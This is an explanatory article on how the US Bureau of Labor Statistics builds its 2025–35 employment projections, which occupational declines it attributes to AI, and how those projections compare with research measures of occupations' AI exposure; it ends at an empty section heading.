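# Occupations the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects to decline because of AI

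## How the Bureau projects employment and where AI enters

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is the federal agency that measures employment, pay and prices. Each year it also publishes employment projections, which estimate how many jobs each industry and occupation will have ten years ahead. The latest round, for 2025–35, came out on 27 August 2026 and covers about 800 occupations in about 300 industries. In *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS projects that total employment will rise 3.5 percent over the decade, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million jobs, after growing 10.9 percent in the decade to 2025.

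Students, parents, jobseekers and career counselors use the projections to judge which jobs will be in demand. State workforce agencies base their state and local projections on the national ones, and policymakers use both when deciding which training programs to fund. BLS warns that its projections describe what would happen under stated assumptions and are not forecasts. It advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of a change than to the exact number.

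Since the 2023–33 projections, BLS economists have accounted for effects of AI in some occupations. They project declines in several of these, including customer service representatives.

### From the labor force to the occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' basic method for projecting employment has changed little since the late 1970s. Its handbook chapter *Employment Projections* divides the work into six steps: labor force, aggregate economy, final demand, industry output, industry employment and occupational employment.

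BLS economists start with the Census Bureau's population projections. They estimate what fraction of each age, sex, race and ethnic group will be working or looking for work, then add up the groups to get the labor force. That total constrains a macroeconomic model, licensed from S&P Global, which projects gross domestic product (GDP) and total employment. The economists then split GDP into the goods and services that final buyers purchase, and use input-output tables to work out what every industry must produce, including inputs such as the steel in a car. They estimate the hours of work each industry needs from its output, wages relative to prices, and a time trend that stands for technological change. According to the BLS *Employment Projections Methods Overview*, the economists may repeat the sequence several times until the results agree.

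Occupations come last. The National Employment Matrix is a table that crosses occupations with industries. Each cell rests on a staffing share, the fraction of an industry's jobs that belongs to one occupation. For the base year BLS takes most of these shares from its employer survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS). For the final year its economists decide which shares will rise or fall. An occupation's wage and salary employment is then a sum over industries:

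jobs in occupation *o* = Σ over industries *i* of (jobs in industry *i* × staffing share of *o* in *i*)

BLS projects self-employed workers in a similar way, at a coarser level of detail, and adds them in.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an occupation exists in only one industry, which grows from 1,000,000 to 1,040,000 jobs over the decade. The economists judge that AI will let fewer workers do the same work, so they lower the occupation's staffing share from 5 to 4.5 percent. The occupation falls from 50,000 jobs to 46,800, a decline of 6.4 percent. At an unchanged share it would have grown to 52,000. The lower share reduces the projection by 5,200 jobs, and industry growth offsets 2,000 of that loss.

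If the industry instead grows to 1,200,000 jobs, with the same fall in share, the occupation ends the decade at 54,000 jobs, up 8 percent, even though the lower share reduces its employment by 6,000 jobs, more than before. If the industry shrinks to 900,000 jobs and the share stays the same, the occupation loses 10 percent of its jobs without any change in how the industry staffs its work. The net change in an occupation's employment therefore does not measure AI's effect, and an occupation can grow even when AI reduces demand for its workers. For example, in an overview of the 2024–34 round, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected AI tools for medical coding to moderate demand for medical records specialists, but still projected growth of 7.1 percent because demand for healthcare is so strong. The BLS *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* cautions that the projections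 "cannot be used to isolate the impact of a single factor or technology."

The staffing shares in an industry must also add up to 100 percent. When the economists cut one occupation's share, the others scale up, and BLS reviews the result for unintended changes. In the first version of the example, the 5,200 jobs go to the industry's other occupations, unless BLS separately lowers its projection for the whole industry.

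Employers can still hire in an occupation that is projected to decline, because people retire or move to other kinds of work. In most occupations, those departures create many more openings than growth does.

### Where AI enters the calculation

A new technology can reach the figures through two channels, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains to users. It can make an industry's workers more productive, so that the industry needs fewer of them for a given output, or it can affect some kinds of worker more than others and so shift the staffing shares. (Readers who look up that explanation will find "Super Intelligence or SI" where they expect AI. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to change the term, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.)

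AI also creates demand, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts for earlier in its projections, through industry output. The Bureau projects that utilities will be the fastest-growing sector from 2025 to 2035, at 9.8 percent, and attributes nearly all of that job growth to electric power, for which AI is raising demand. It projects that the industry that includes computing infrastructure and web hosting will grow by 25.1 percent, or 120,400 jobs.

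The declines that BLS links to AI come mostly from changes in staffing shares. BLS economists set these shares by reading research and news, interviewing experts, and studying historical data and outside projections. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* reports that for the 2025–35 round they considered large language models (the text systems behind chatbots), image and video generators, and agentic AI, which carries out multistep tasks with little supervision. BLS has also begun to rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do or already does, but these *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* are a separate product and do not forecast employment.

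BLS Table 1.12 lists the reasons for changing a share. Each row gives an occupation, an industry (or all industries), the kind of change, the direction of the share and a sentence or two stating the reason, or "stated factor". There are five kinds of stated factor, and the examples here come from the 2024–34 edition.

| Kind of factor | What changes | Example, 2024–34 round |
|---|---|---|
| Demand change | What an industry produces | Training and development specialists gain share because AI and other new technology increase the need for continuous training |
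| Productivity change | How an occupation produces its output | Credit analysts lose share because companies use more data and machine learning to assess credit risk |
| Capital/labor substitution | Whether labor or capital performs a task | Compensation and benefits managers lose share because specialized software automates some of their work (BLS cites outsourcing as well) |
| Occupational substitution | Which occupation performs a task | Computer programmers lose share in computer systems design because other computer occupations do more of the programming |
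| Sourcing change | Who employs the workers | Human resources specialists gain share in consulting firms because other companies contract the work out to them |

AI can appear under more than one of these headings, and it can raise or lower an occupation's share, or do both in the same row. BLS expected the share for information security analysts to rise because firms face more cyberattacks, with the increase "offset slightly" by the efficiencies that AI brings to security work. It projected that the occupation would grow 28.5 percent from 2024 to 2034.

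The labels don't reliably show whether BLS expects AI to help workers or replace them. BLS classed the automation of car-damage appraisals as a productivity change, but the automation of database administrators' tasks as capital/labor substitution. A single reason may also cover several technologies. TechInformed, a trade publication, found that in the 2025–35 round BLS attributed the replacement of data-entry work to a mix of AI, machine learning, mobile data capture and optical character recognition.

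According to the handbook chapter, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compare the trends that affect an occupation, judge how much they will raise or lower demand, and combine them into one number for the change in the occupation's staffing share. Readers can calculate much of that combined change from the matrix, which gives employment for both the base year and the final year, although BLS withholds some cells for confidentiality or quality reasons. But neither the handbook chapter nor the table breaks the change down by factor, so where BLS cites both outsourcing and software, readers cannot tell how much of the decline comes from each. Even where AI is the only stated factor, the occupation's share may also have changed because other occupations' shares did.

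### The assumptions that limit AI's effect

BLS assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the final year of its projections, with only frictional unemployment, which exists because people take time to move between jobs. It makes this assumption to keep booms and recessions out of its ten-year projections. Total employment then follows from the size of the labor force, so in the projections AI can move jobs between occupations and industries but cannot leave large numbers of people out of work. The projected rise to 176.2 million jobs is therefore not evidence that AI will not cause mass unemployment.

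An argument about productivity in the technical note to the August 2026 release also assumes full employment. In its industry table for 2025–35, the Bureau projects that output will grow by 2.0 percent a year and employment by 0.3 percent, which implies that output per job will grow by roughly 1.7 percent a year. Suppose AI made workers in every industry 10 percent more productive by 2035 than the Bureau projects. With the same labor force fully employed, the economy would produce 10 percent more. Output and output per job would both be 10 percent higher in each industry, and since jobs equal output divided by output per job, projected employment would not change. An occupation's projected decline would therefore be no steeper.

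The argument works only if buyers want proportionally more of everything. If AI greatly raised productivity in law firms and did little for nursing homes, clients might not buy enough extra legal work to keep every legal worker busy, and jobs would shift between the two industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics accepts that productivity gains could differ in this way and says its methods could capture the differences. But it "has no data on which to base these differential productivity impacts" and regards adjustments without data as highly speculative, so it presents a scenario in which productivity and technology advance as they have in the past.

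BLS analysts still look for individual industries that may depart from past behavior because of new technology, and they change the implied productivity where they see reason to. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025), which describes the 2023–33 round, attributes the projected growth of only 1.6 percent in legal services partly to law firms adopting AI tools. BLS seems to lack a basis for making such adjustments across the whole economy.

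BLS makes such adjustments conservatively and only with convincing evidence. Machovec and colleagues, who work on the projections, give two older technologies as examples. In the early 2000s digital cameras were already displacing film, and the path to wider use was clear, so BLS projected a decline of 23.6 percent in photographic process workers for 2004–14 before the historical data showed any loss. Employment actually fell by about two-thirds. In the 2010s BLS made no adjustment to truck drivers for self-driving vehicles, because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay them. Employment of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. Machovec and colleagues judged the timing and scale of many possible effects of generative AI too uncertain to include in the projections.

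BLS has a reasonable case for this caution. An occupation consists of many tasks, employers need time to work out how to use a new tool, and a tool can change how people work without changing how many of them an employer needs, as smartphones did in many workplaces. In its AI factsheet, BLS says the assumption that change will follow its historical pace has "generally proven strong." But a good record with earlier technologies cannot settle whether the assumption holds for AI, because the worry is that AI may spread faster than they did.

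The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) acknowledges in the technical note that recent developments in AI have raised the prospect of faster technological progress than in the past. If technology were to advance much more rapidly, the historical relationships behind the projections would probably no longer hold, and BLS warns that its methods would then be "unlikely to yield reasonable results." It responds to this risk by issuing new projections every year. Each set can reflect only what BLS economists knew when they finished it, which was in June 2024 for the 2023–33 projections.

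## Which declines the Bureau attributes to AI

BLS gives its reasons for a projected decline in several places. Table 1.12 briefly states the factors. An overview article for each round of projections discusses groups of occupations at more length, and the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a career guide, describes the outlook for about 600 occupations. BLS sometimes attributes a decline to AI in one of these sources and to automation, without mentioning AI, in another.

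The longest discussion of AI is in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34*, published in January 2026. In it, BLS lists 24 occupations that it expects AI to affect and projects that ten of them will shrink, but warns that its examples "should not be considered exhaustive or definitive." The matching article for 2025–35, by Machovec and Rieley, is due in fall 2026 according to BLS's *Projections Overviews*, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. For now, the reasons behind the newest figures have to come from the August release, the Handbook and press accounts of the new Table 1.12.

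### Declines where BLS names AI

Insurance claims adjusters assess damage to property, often a house or a car, and estimate what the insurer should pay. Insurers already use drones to photograph some sites instead of sending an examiner, according to Machovec and colleagues, who expect AI to analyze the photographs and produce the first payout estimate, which an adjuster traditionally prepared. They also expect AI to summarize policies and other documents. Fewer adjusters could then handle the same number of claims. In explaining its 2024–34 projection, the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote that software and AI "will automate much of this work." Its latest projection is a decline of 5.5 percent, or 20,600 jobs, from 2025 to 2035.

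Auto damage appraisers can use the same kind of software on cars and trucks. There are only 13,500 of them, and BLS projects that their number will fall by 8.7 percent. The decline may be steeper than for adjusters because estimating damage makes up more of an appraiser's job, though BLS does not explain the difference.

For medical transcriptionists, who turn clinicians' recordings into written records, AI is the only cause that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gives in its 2024–34 stated factor. AI tools can transcribe the recordings, so BLS classes the change as capital/labor substitution. For 2025–35, BLS projects a decline of 4.4 percent, or 1,900 jobs. This decline is small given that AI can do the occupation's central task, partly because healthcare is growing. BLS projects 9.5 percent growth in private healthcare and social assistance. If every transcriptionist worked in that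 sector and their share of its jobs stayed constant, the occupation would grow from 42,000 jobs to about 46,000. BLS projects 40,200, so under these simplified assumptions their share falls by about 13 percent.

Customer service representatives are by far the largest of these occupations, with about 2.7 million jobs in 2025. In its 2024–34 projections, BLS attributes their falling share to "advances in speech and language processing" that let computers handle more customer interactions. This describes AI without naming it, but TechInformed reports that BLS also cites AI by name in its 2025–35 projections.

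The new Handbook profile, by contrast, does not mention AI. In it, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects less demand for representatives, especially in retail, as automation continues and customers do simple tasks themselves through self-service systems, social media and mobile applications. Customers don't need AI to change a delivery address in an app, so some of the projected loss of 141,800 jobs would probably occur without it. BLS also expects some companies to keep in-house service centers for complicated requests, such as refunds or insurance coverage, because good service sets them apart from competitors. In local government hospitals, it expected the representatives' share to rise in 2024–34 because federal payments depend partly on patient satisfaction.

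BLS projects a much steeper decline for data entry keyers, of 25.5 percent, or 33,600 jobs. AI is only one of the four technologies to which BLS attributes this decline. Another, optical character recognition (which converts images of text into characters a computer can process), has been in use for decades, so it would be wrong to attribute all 33,600 job losses to recent AI.

AI plays a smaller part in the projected decline of broadcast announcers and disc jockeys, which is 7.6 percent, or 1,700 jobs, for 2025–35. BLS first cites radio stations that merge or drop their announcers, then adds that AI-generated voices will "further reduce" the need for announcers.

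### Borderline cases

BLS projects that the number of credit analysts, who judge how risky it is to lend to a person or company, will fall 4.3 percent by 2035, and it cites machine learning as a reason. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A model trained on past loans can score an applicant's risk automatically, so analysts have less to do per application. This decline counts as AI-related under any ordinary definition, although lenders used such scoring well before chatbots.

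The case is weaker for word processors and typists, who top the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* with a projected fall of 34.4 percent. According to TechInformed, the Bureau attributes the decline both to other workers taking over the typing and to machine learning automating some of it. The first reason may account for more of the decline, because people have been typing their own documents since personal computers reached their desks.

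For other shrinking occupations, BLS mentions only software or automation, not AI. In its 2024–34 table, BLS says insurance underwriters (down 3.8 percent in 2025–35) lose share to "automated underwriting systems", which could run on fixed rules, machine learning or both. Telephone operators (down 27.6 percent) lose share to automated phone systems, which could also use AI.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that employment of computer programmers will fall by 7.3 percent, or 8,100 jobs, in 2025–35. It is less clear whether BLS attributes this decline to AI. Its explanation for 2024–34 was that programming "continues to be automated" and that other computer occupations increasingly do the work, but it didn't name AI. Machovec and colleagues describe programming as an activity to which large language models are well suited, so AI is plausibly part of the automation BLS has in mind.

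Discussions of AI and the projections rarely mention computer user support specialists, though there is good reason to include them. BLS expected companies to solve more computer problems with "automated tools such as chatbots", which it classed as partly a productivity change and partly a change in sourcing. It now projects a loss of 26,200 jobs in the occupation, more than among claims adjusters. Some chatbots follow simple scripts, but many newer ones run on large language models.

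The overview article and Table 1.12 differ on several clerical jobs. In the 2024–34 overview, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that AI would limit demand for procurement clerks, billing clerks and credit authorizers. In Table 1.12 for the same round, it cited only automation or billing software for these jobs. For receptionists, BLS cited automated phone trees in most of the economy and AI-enhanced software only at certain insurance carriers.

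A count based strictly on the word "AI" in Table 1.12 would therefore be lower than one based on the overview. BLS has not always tried to separate AI from information technology. Its July summary, *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), lists nine of the overview's ten declining occupations under the two together.

### Changes from round to round

For each round of projections, the table gives the percent change in employment over the decade, followed by the change in jobs. The 2024–34 figures for data entry keyers, word processors and telephone operators come from Singulariki's *Job outlook*, an unofficial site that republishes BLS data. A dash marks a round left out of the comparison.

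| Occupation | Technology BLS cites | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | Speech and language processing, AI | −5.0% | −5.5% (−153,700) | −5.3% (−141,800) |
| Claims adjusters | Software and AI | −4.4% | −5.1% (−18,200) | −5.5% (−20,600) |
| Auto damage appraisers | Specialized software and AI | −9.2% | – | −8.7% (−1,200) |
| Medical transcriptionists | AI | −4.7% | −4.9% (−2,200) | −4.4% (−1,900) |
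| Data entry keyers | AI and three other technologies | – | −25.9% | −25.5% (−33,600) |
| Credit analysts | Machine learning | −3.9% | – | −4.3% (−2,800) |
| Word processors and typists | Machine learning | – | −36.1% | −34.4% (−13,900) |
| Telephone operators | Automated phone systems | – | −27.5% | −27.6% (−1,000) |
| General secretaries | AI | – | −1.6% (−30,800) | −6.0% (−114,100) |
| Paralegals | AI | +1.2% (+4,300) | +0.2% (+600) | −0.3% (−1,100) |
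| Graphic designers | Generative AI | – | +2.1% (+5,700) | −1.7% (−4,200) |
| Medical secretaries | AI | – | +4.2% (+35,300) | +4.8% (+47,100) |

The best-known projected declines have hardly grown. Only the projection for claims adjusters worsened steadily over the three rounds, by about one percentage point. The figure for customer service representatives worsened and then eased slightly, and the projected job loss is smaller partly because the starting employment level is lower. Medical transcriptionists and auto damage appraisers have a slightly better outlook than in the 2023–33 projections. BLS advises readers to look at direction and relative size, so differences of half a point probably mean very little. BLS prepared all three rounds after ChatGPT's release, so the table also cannot show how much that release changed the outlook.

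Projections changed more for the other 24 occupations that BLS discussed under AI in its 2024–34 overview. In the 2025–35 round, 14 have a weaker outlook and ten a stronger one, even though projected growth in total employment rose from 3.1 to 3.5 percent. BLS now projects declines in five occupations it previously expected to grow: graphic designers, paralegals, tutors, special effects artists and animators, and sales representatives for nontechnical goods in wholesale and manufacturing. Their combined projected loss is small, about 17,100 jobs, and for three of the five the change is less than half a percent of employment. Still, BLS now projects declines in 15 of the 24 occupations, up from ten.

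The largest revision is for general secretaries, excluding legal, medical and executive secretaries. Their projected loss rose from 30,800 jobs to 114,100. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has not yet explained why. In the August release, BLS says only that automation tools, "including those powered by AI," are likely to reduce demand for several office occupations. Over the same two rounds of projections, the projected loss among executive secretaries fell from 7,900 jobs to 100, so a general change in BLS's view of AI does not explain the revision for general secretaries well.

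### The size of the declines

The ten declining occupations in the 2024–34 overview were projected to lose about 231,000 jobs, two-thirds of them in customer service. In the 2025–35 projections, the same ten occupations lose about 294,200 jobs, with customer service accounting for 48 percent and general secretaries for 39 percent. Excluding general secretaries, the projected loss fell from 200,300 jobs to 180,100.

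These sums are only a rough measure of what BLS attributes to AI. They leave out occupations that grow despite AI, as well as data entry keyers, auto damage appraisers and credit analysts, which are not on the overview's list. They also include jobs that would disappear through older kinds of automation.

The 294,200 jobs equal less than 0.2 percent of total employment in 2025, and BLS projects that the economy will add 5.9 million jobs over the decade. A large percentage decline in an occupation may also involve few people. BLS projects that employment of word processors will fall more than six times as fast as employment of customer service representatives, but with about a tenth as many jobs lost.

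The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only part of the projected job loss in office and administrative support to AI. It projects that the group will lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any major occupational group and close to the 761,900 in the previous round. Seven of the ten occupations belong to this group, and their combined loss of 270,000 jobs equals 36 percent of its net decline. Bookkeeping clerks are projected to lose another 85,600 jobs and bank tellers 44,700. In the 2024–34 projections, the Bureau cited automated bookkeeping software for the decline in bookkeepers, and online banking, better cash machines and video kiosks for the decline in tellers.

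Outside office work, BLS projects that cashiers will lose 200,600 jobs, more than customer service representatives. It attributed cashiers' falling share of employment in 2024–34 to online shopping and self-checkout. BLS therefore does not connect some of the largest projected losses to technology with AI.

The projected losses are also small compared with ordinary turnover. BLS expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 141,800 over ten years, but it also expects about 289,500 openings a year, or roughly 2.9 million over the same period.

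### Why AI does not always lead to a projected decline

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected demand for healthcare to outweigh the efficiency that AI brings to medical secretaries' work on billing and insurance claims. It reasoned similarly about medical records specialists and about radiologists, who use AI to help read scans. Projected growth in all three occupations is a little faster for 2025–35 than in the previous round. The Bureau said that better AI translation reduces demand for interpreters and translators, who have no similar growth in healthcare demand to offset it, but their projected growth still rose slightly, from 1.7 to 2.0 percent.

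BLS expects AI to affect lawyers and paralegals differently, although both use the same technology. Machovec and colleagues expected it to affect paralegals more than other legal occupations because language models can search and summarize many documents. Lawyers would also become more productive, but someone has to check the output for errors and invented facts, and clients may want advice from a person. Lower costs could let firms charge less, and lawyers could use the time they save to prepare for trials or find clients. BLS projected 2023–33 growth of 5.2 percent for lawyers and 1.2 percent for paralegals. The latest figures show a wider gap, with 4.7 percent growth for lawyers and a 0.3 percent decline for paralegals, though the paralegal figure is better described as little change.

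The projection for graphic designers has changed more, from slow growth in the 2024–34 overview to a loss of 4,200 jobs now. In that overview, BLS already expected generative AI to limit demand by speeding up first drafts and prototypes. In its August release, BLS says that generative AI "may limit demand" for some jobs in arts, design and media, but it does not single out designers. It is reasonable to suspect that AI is behind the change, but BLS has not yet attributed this decline to it.

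Machovec and colleagues argued in the February 2025 case studies that AI could raise demand for software developers as well as reduce it. If each developer produces more, software becomes cheaper and customers may buy more of it. Companies also need developers to build and maintain AI systems. The researchers found "no clear evidence" that productivity gains would outweigh this demand. BLS has lowered its growth projection for developers twice, from 17.9 percent for 2023–33 to 15.8 percent for 2024–34 and now 10.2 percent, but it still projects 174,700 more jobs.

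The original reasoning has held up less well for database administrators. Machovec and colleagues acknowledged that AI could do many of their tasks, such as generating code, and cited an industry survey in which over half of respondents used AI for database management or were considering it. They still expected companies' need for better data systems to outweigh this, and BLS projected growth of 8.2 percent. For 2024–34, BLS projects a decline of 0.1 percent, on the grounds that the work is "increasingly automated and consolidated into other roles." It still projects growth of 9.4 percent for database architects, who design the systems.

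BLS has revised its projection for personal financial advisors even more, from 17.1 percent growth for 2023–33 to 1.4 percent for 2025–35. It is unclear how much of this revision is due to AI. Advisors compete with "robo-advisors", apps that automatically recommend how to save and invest. In the case studies, BLS expected human advisors to keep their customers because older people have more complicated finances and trust the apps less. Only 5.9 percent of robo-advisor users in a 2023 survey were in their sixties or older. In its 2024–34 projections, BLS still expected the advisors' share to rise in the main financial industries, with robo-advisors offsetting only part of the increase.

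## How the projections compare with measures of AI exposure

Researchers often estimate how AI might affect jobs by scoring each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. A projected decline also depends on demand for the work, how quickly employers adopt AI and whether regulation slows them. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), criticizes exposure scores for measuring only whether AI could do a task. The scores leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely employers are to use AI for a task, and how soon.

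Exposure can even raise demand for workers. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) model workers who divide their time among several tasks. If a technology takes over most of an occupation's work, as automatic switching did for telephone operators, employers need far fewer workers. If it takes over one narrow task, such as an academic economist's expense reports, workers can spend the time on their other tasks, and demand for these workers may fall less or rise. Two occupations with the same average exposure can therefore fare differently if AI affects all of the tasks in one but only a few in the other.

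### How researchers score exposure

Most AI exposure scores start from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The best-known score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023), which used ratings by people and by the language model GPT-4. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores.

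In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published a measure called observed exposure. It combines Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings with records of what people use Claude for. A task counts only if its rating is at least 0.5 and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) gives the threshold as 100 observations. Massenkoff and McCrory give full weight to tasks that Claude carries out automatically and half weight to tasks in which it assists a person. They then average the tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

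Suppose clerks spend 40 percent of their time answering routine letters, 40 percent updating a company database and 20 percent greeting visitors. A language model alone could halve the time spent on letters, but halving the database time would require extra software. Weighted by time, the theoretical score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. If people often use Claude to help with the letters but not with the database, observed exposure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percent. If companies then let Claude answer the letters by itself, observed exposure doubles to 40 percent, even though the AI is no more capable.

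The half weight for tasks that need extra software is a judgment about how much unrealized potential should count. The clerks' theoretical score would be 0.4 with a weight of zero and 0.8 with full weight. Mouchel and colleagues had seven language models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, and adjusted the results to match observed use of Claude. With the usual half weight, fewer workers are exposed under their index than under Eloundou's, but with a weight of zero, more are. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right.

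Theoretical and observed exposure can differ widely. Massenkoff and McCrory scored computer and mathematical occupations at 94 percent for theoretical exposure but 33 percent for observed exposure. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it. They suggest that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks may slow AI adoption for some tasks, and that models may not yet be good enough at others.

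Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are also near the top, at 67 percent. BLS projects that employment will decline in all three occupations. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have an observed exposure of zero.

### The BLS exposure categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own AI exposure categories with the 2025–35 projections. It combined five existing measures, three theoretical and two observed, and did not score any tasks itself.

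The theoretical measures include Eloundou's and one by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had an older language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rate tasks under the same framework. Felten, Raj and Seamans instead asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require, using data from 2020. The observed measures are Anthropic's and Microsoft's. Microsoft's matches conversations with its Copilot assistant to work activities and accounts for how often the AI succeeded.

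BLS combines them as follows:

1. It matches the scores from each source to the 831 detailed occupations in its projections.
2. It converts each score to a percentile rank, the fraction of occupations in the same source with a lower score. Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their measure, so BLS ranks occupations on each version and takes the median.
3. It estimates missing ranks from the other sources and the occupation's major group. This affects 211 of 4,155 ranks, spread over 75 occupations.
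4. It takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of the two observed ranks, which is simply their average.
5. A clustering algorithm uses these two medians to sort the occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high.

For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90 and observed ranks of 0.60 and 0.80 would enter the last step with a theoretical median of 0.85 and an observed median of 0.70.

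Because BLS uses ranks, the categories show only how occupations compare with one another. If AI improved enough to double every occupation's score, no category would change. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the "very high" group, but this doesn't mean that AI can do most of the work in them.

The five sources also overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than five separate sources would. Eisfeldt and colleagues use Eloundou's framework, and Anthropic uses Eloundou's ratings to decide which tasks can count. Where the Eloundou and Eisfeldt ranks are close, the theoretical median will be close to them too, whatever Felten's survey found.

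The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the theoretical sources reflect AI capabilities no later than mid-2023, and that the observed ones may overrepresent early adopters. Most of the sources leave out image and video generation, so the categories may understate the exposure of graphic designers, whose employment BLS now projects to decline. The sources also treat an occupation's tasks as independent, although speeding up one task may save little time if a slower task delays the rest. The 2025–35 projections draw on newer evidence, including research on agentic AI.

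The categories do not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them. Customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but BLS projects that employment will fall by about 5 percent for representatives and grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers by 2035. Whole groups of occupations with similar exposure also have different projections. Office and administrative occupations have a theoretical score of 90 percent and computer and mathematical occupations have 94 percent, but BLS projects a 4 percent decline for the office group and 7 percent growth for the computer group.

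Education separates growing from shrinking occupations better than AI exposure does. Michael Horrigan, who worked at BLS for more than 30 years and now heads the Upjohn Institute, a research organization, and his colleague Erik Vasilauskas divided occupations into four groups by exposure. BLS projected growth in all four groups for 2024–34, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026). Within the most exposed group, BLS projected growth of 7.2 percent in occupations that typically require at least a bachelor's degree, but declines of 4.2 percent in those that require some college or an associate's degree and 3.6 percent in those that require a high school diploma or less. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* describes a similar divide in the 2023–33 projections.

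The Upjohn Institute suggests that AI may complement professionals and take over more of the routine clerical work. That is plausible, but the projections can't confirm it, because they reflect many factors besides AI.

### Observed exposure and projected growth

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure with the 2024–34 projections, giving more weight to occupations with more workers. BLS projected 0.6 percentage points less growth over the decade for every 10 percentage points of additional observed exposure. The Eloundou score alone showed no such correlation. This makes sense if jobs with high theoretical exposure include many computer jobs that BLS expects to grow, as well as office jobs that it expects to shrink.

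The relationship between observed exposure and projected growth is weak, as Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge. It implies that data entry keyers, with 67 percent observed exposure, should have about 4 percentage points less projected growth than an occupation with none, but BLS projected in that round that their employment would fall by 25.9 percent. Most of the difference between occupations' projections must come from something other than observed exposure.

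It is also unclear how much of the relationship depends on who uses Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4 percent of US jobs but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude, while food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and account for 0.7 percent of those conversations. An occupation may therefore have a low observed score because few of its workers use Claude, even if AI would be useful for the work.

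To correct for this, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. An occupation with 2 percent of conversations and 1 percent of jobs has its score halved. They rerun the comparison using the same projections, employment weights and occupations. Before the correction, projected growth is 0.70 points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (a typical difference between occupations, here about 13 percentage points). After the correction, it is 0.38 points lower, a difference only just distinguishable from zero.

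They also replaced Anthropic's measure with others. In the table, a negative number means that BLS projects less growth for more exposed occupations.

| Exposure measure | Difference in projected growth, 2024–34, per standard deviation (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's observed exposure | −0.70 | 0.18 |
| The same, reweighted to the workforce | −0.38 | 0.17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −1.50 | 0.24 |
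| Claude consumer conversations, December 2024 | +0.43 | 0.34 |
| Claude consumer conversations, February 2026 | −0.68 | 0.29 |
| Claude business use through software, February 2026 | +0.34 | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT | +1.74 | 0.14 |
| Workers' own reports of using AI at work | +1.67 | 0.46 |

The results range from clearly negative to clearly positive, but they don't deserve equal weight. The ChatGPT data cover only broad groups of occupations, so the small standard error probably overstates their precision. Unlike observed exposure, the conversation shares for Claude and ChatGPT also don't account for the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do. Still, a researcher who started with one of the other measures could have reached the opposite conclusion. According to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, studies based on exposure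 scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects of AI.

The survey data that Yin and Ogut reproduce help explain the positive result for workers' own reports. In those data, 47.9 percent of computer and mathematical workers had used generative AI at work in the past month, compared with 18.5 percent of office and administrative workers. BLS expects the first group to grow and the second to shrink. AI can also replace workers who never use it themselves. When a chatbot answers a customer, the representative who would have taken the call doesn't appear in a survey as a user of AI. Anthropic's measure can capture some of this, because it includes requests that companies' software sends to Claude automatically.

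Yin and Ogut's correction can penalize an occupation for having many users, even if those users barely raised its score. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered once it passes the threshold, so thousands of further conversations may add little to an occupation's score, but the correction still divides by the share of conversations. It also favors large occupations, ranking customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers highest. Yin and Ogut present 0.38 and 0.70 as the two ends of a range, and even that range depends on an assumption about which tasks people bring to Claude, which current data can't test. The lower figure shows that the result is sensitive to who uses Claude, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

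### Whether the agreement supports the exposure measure

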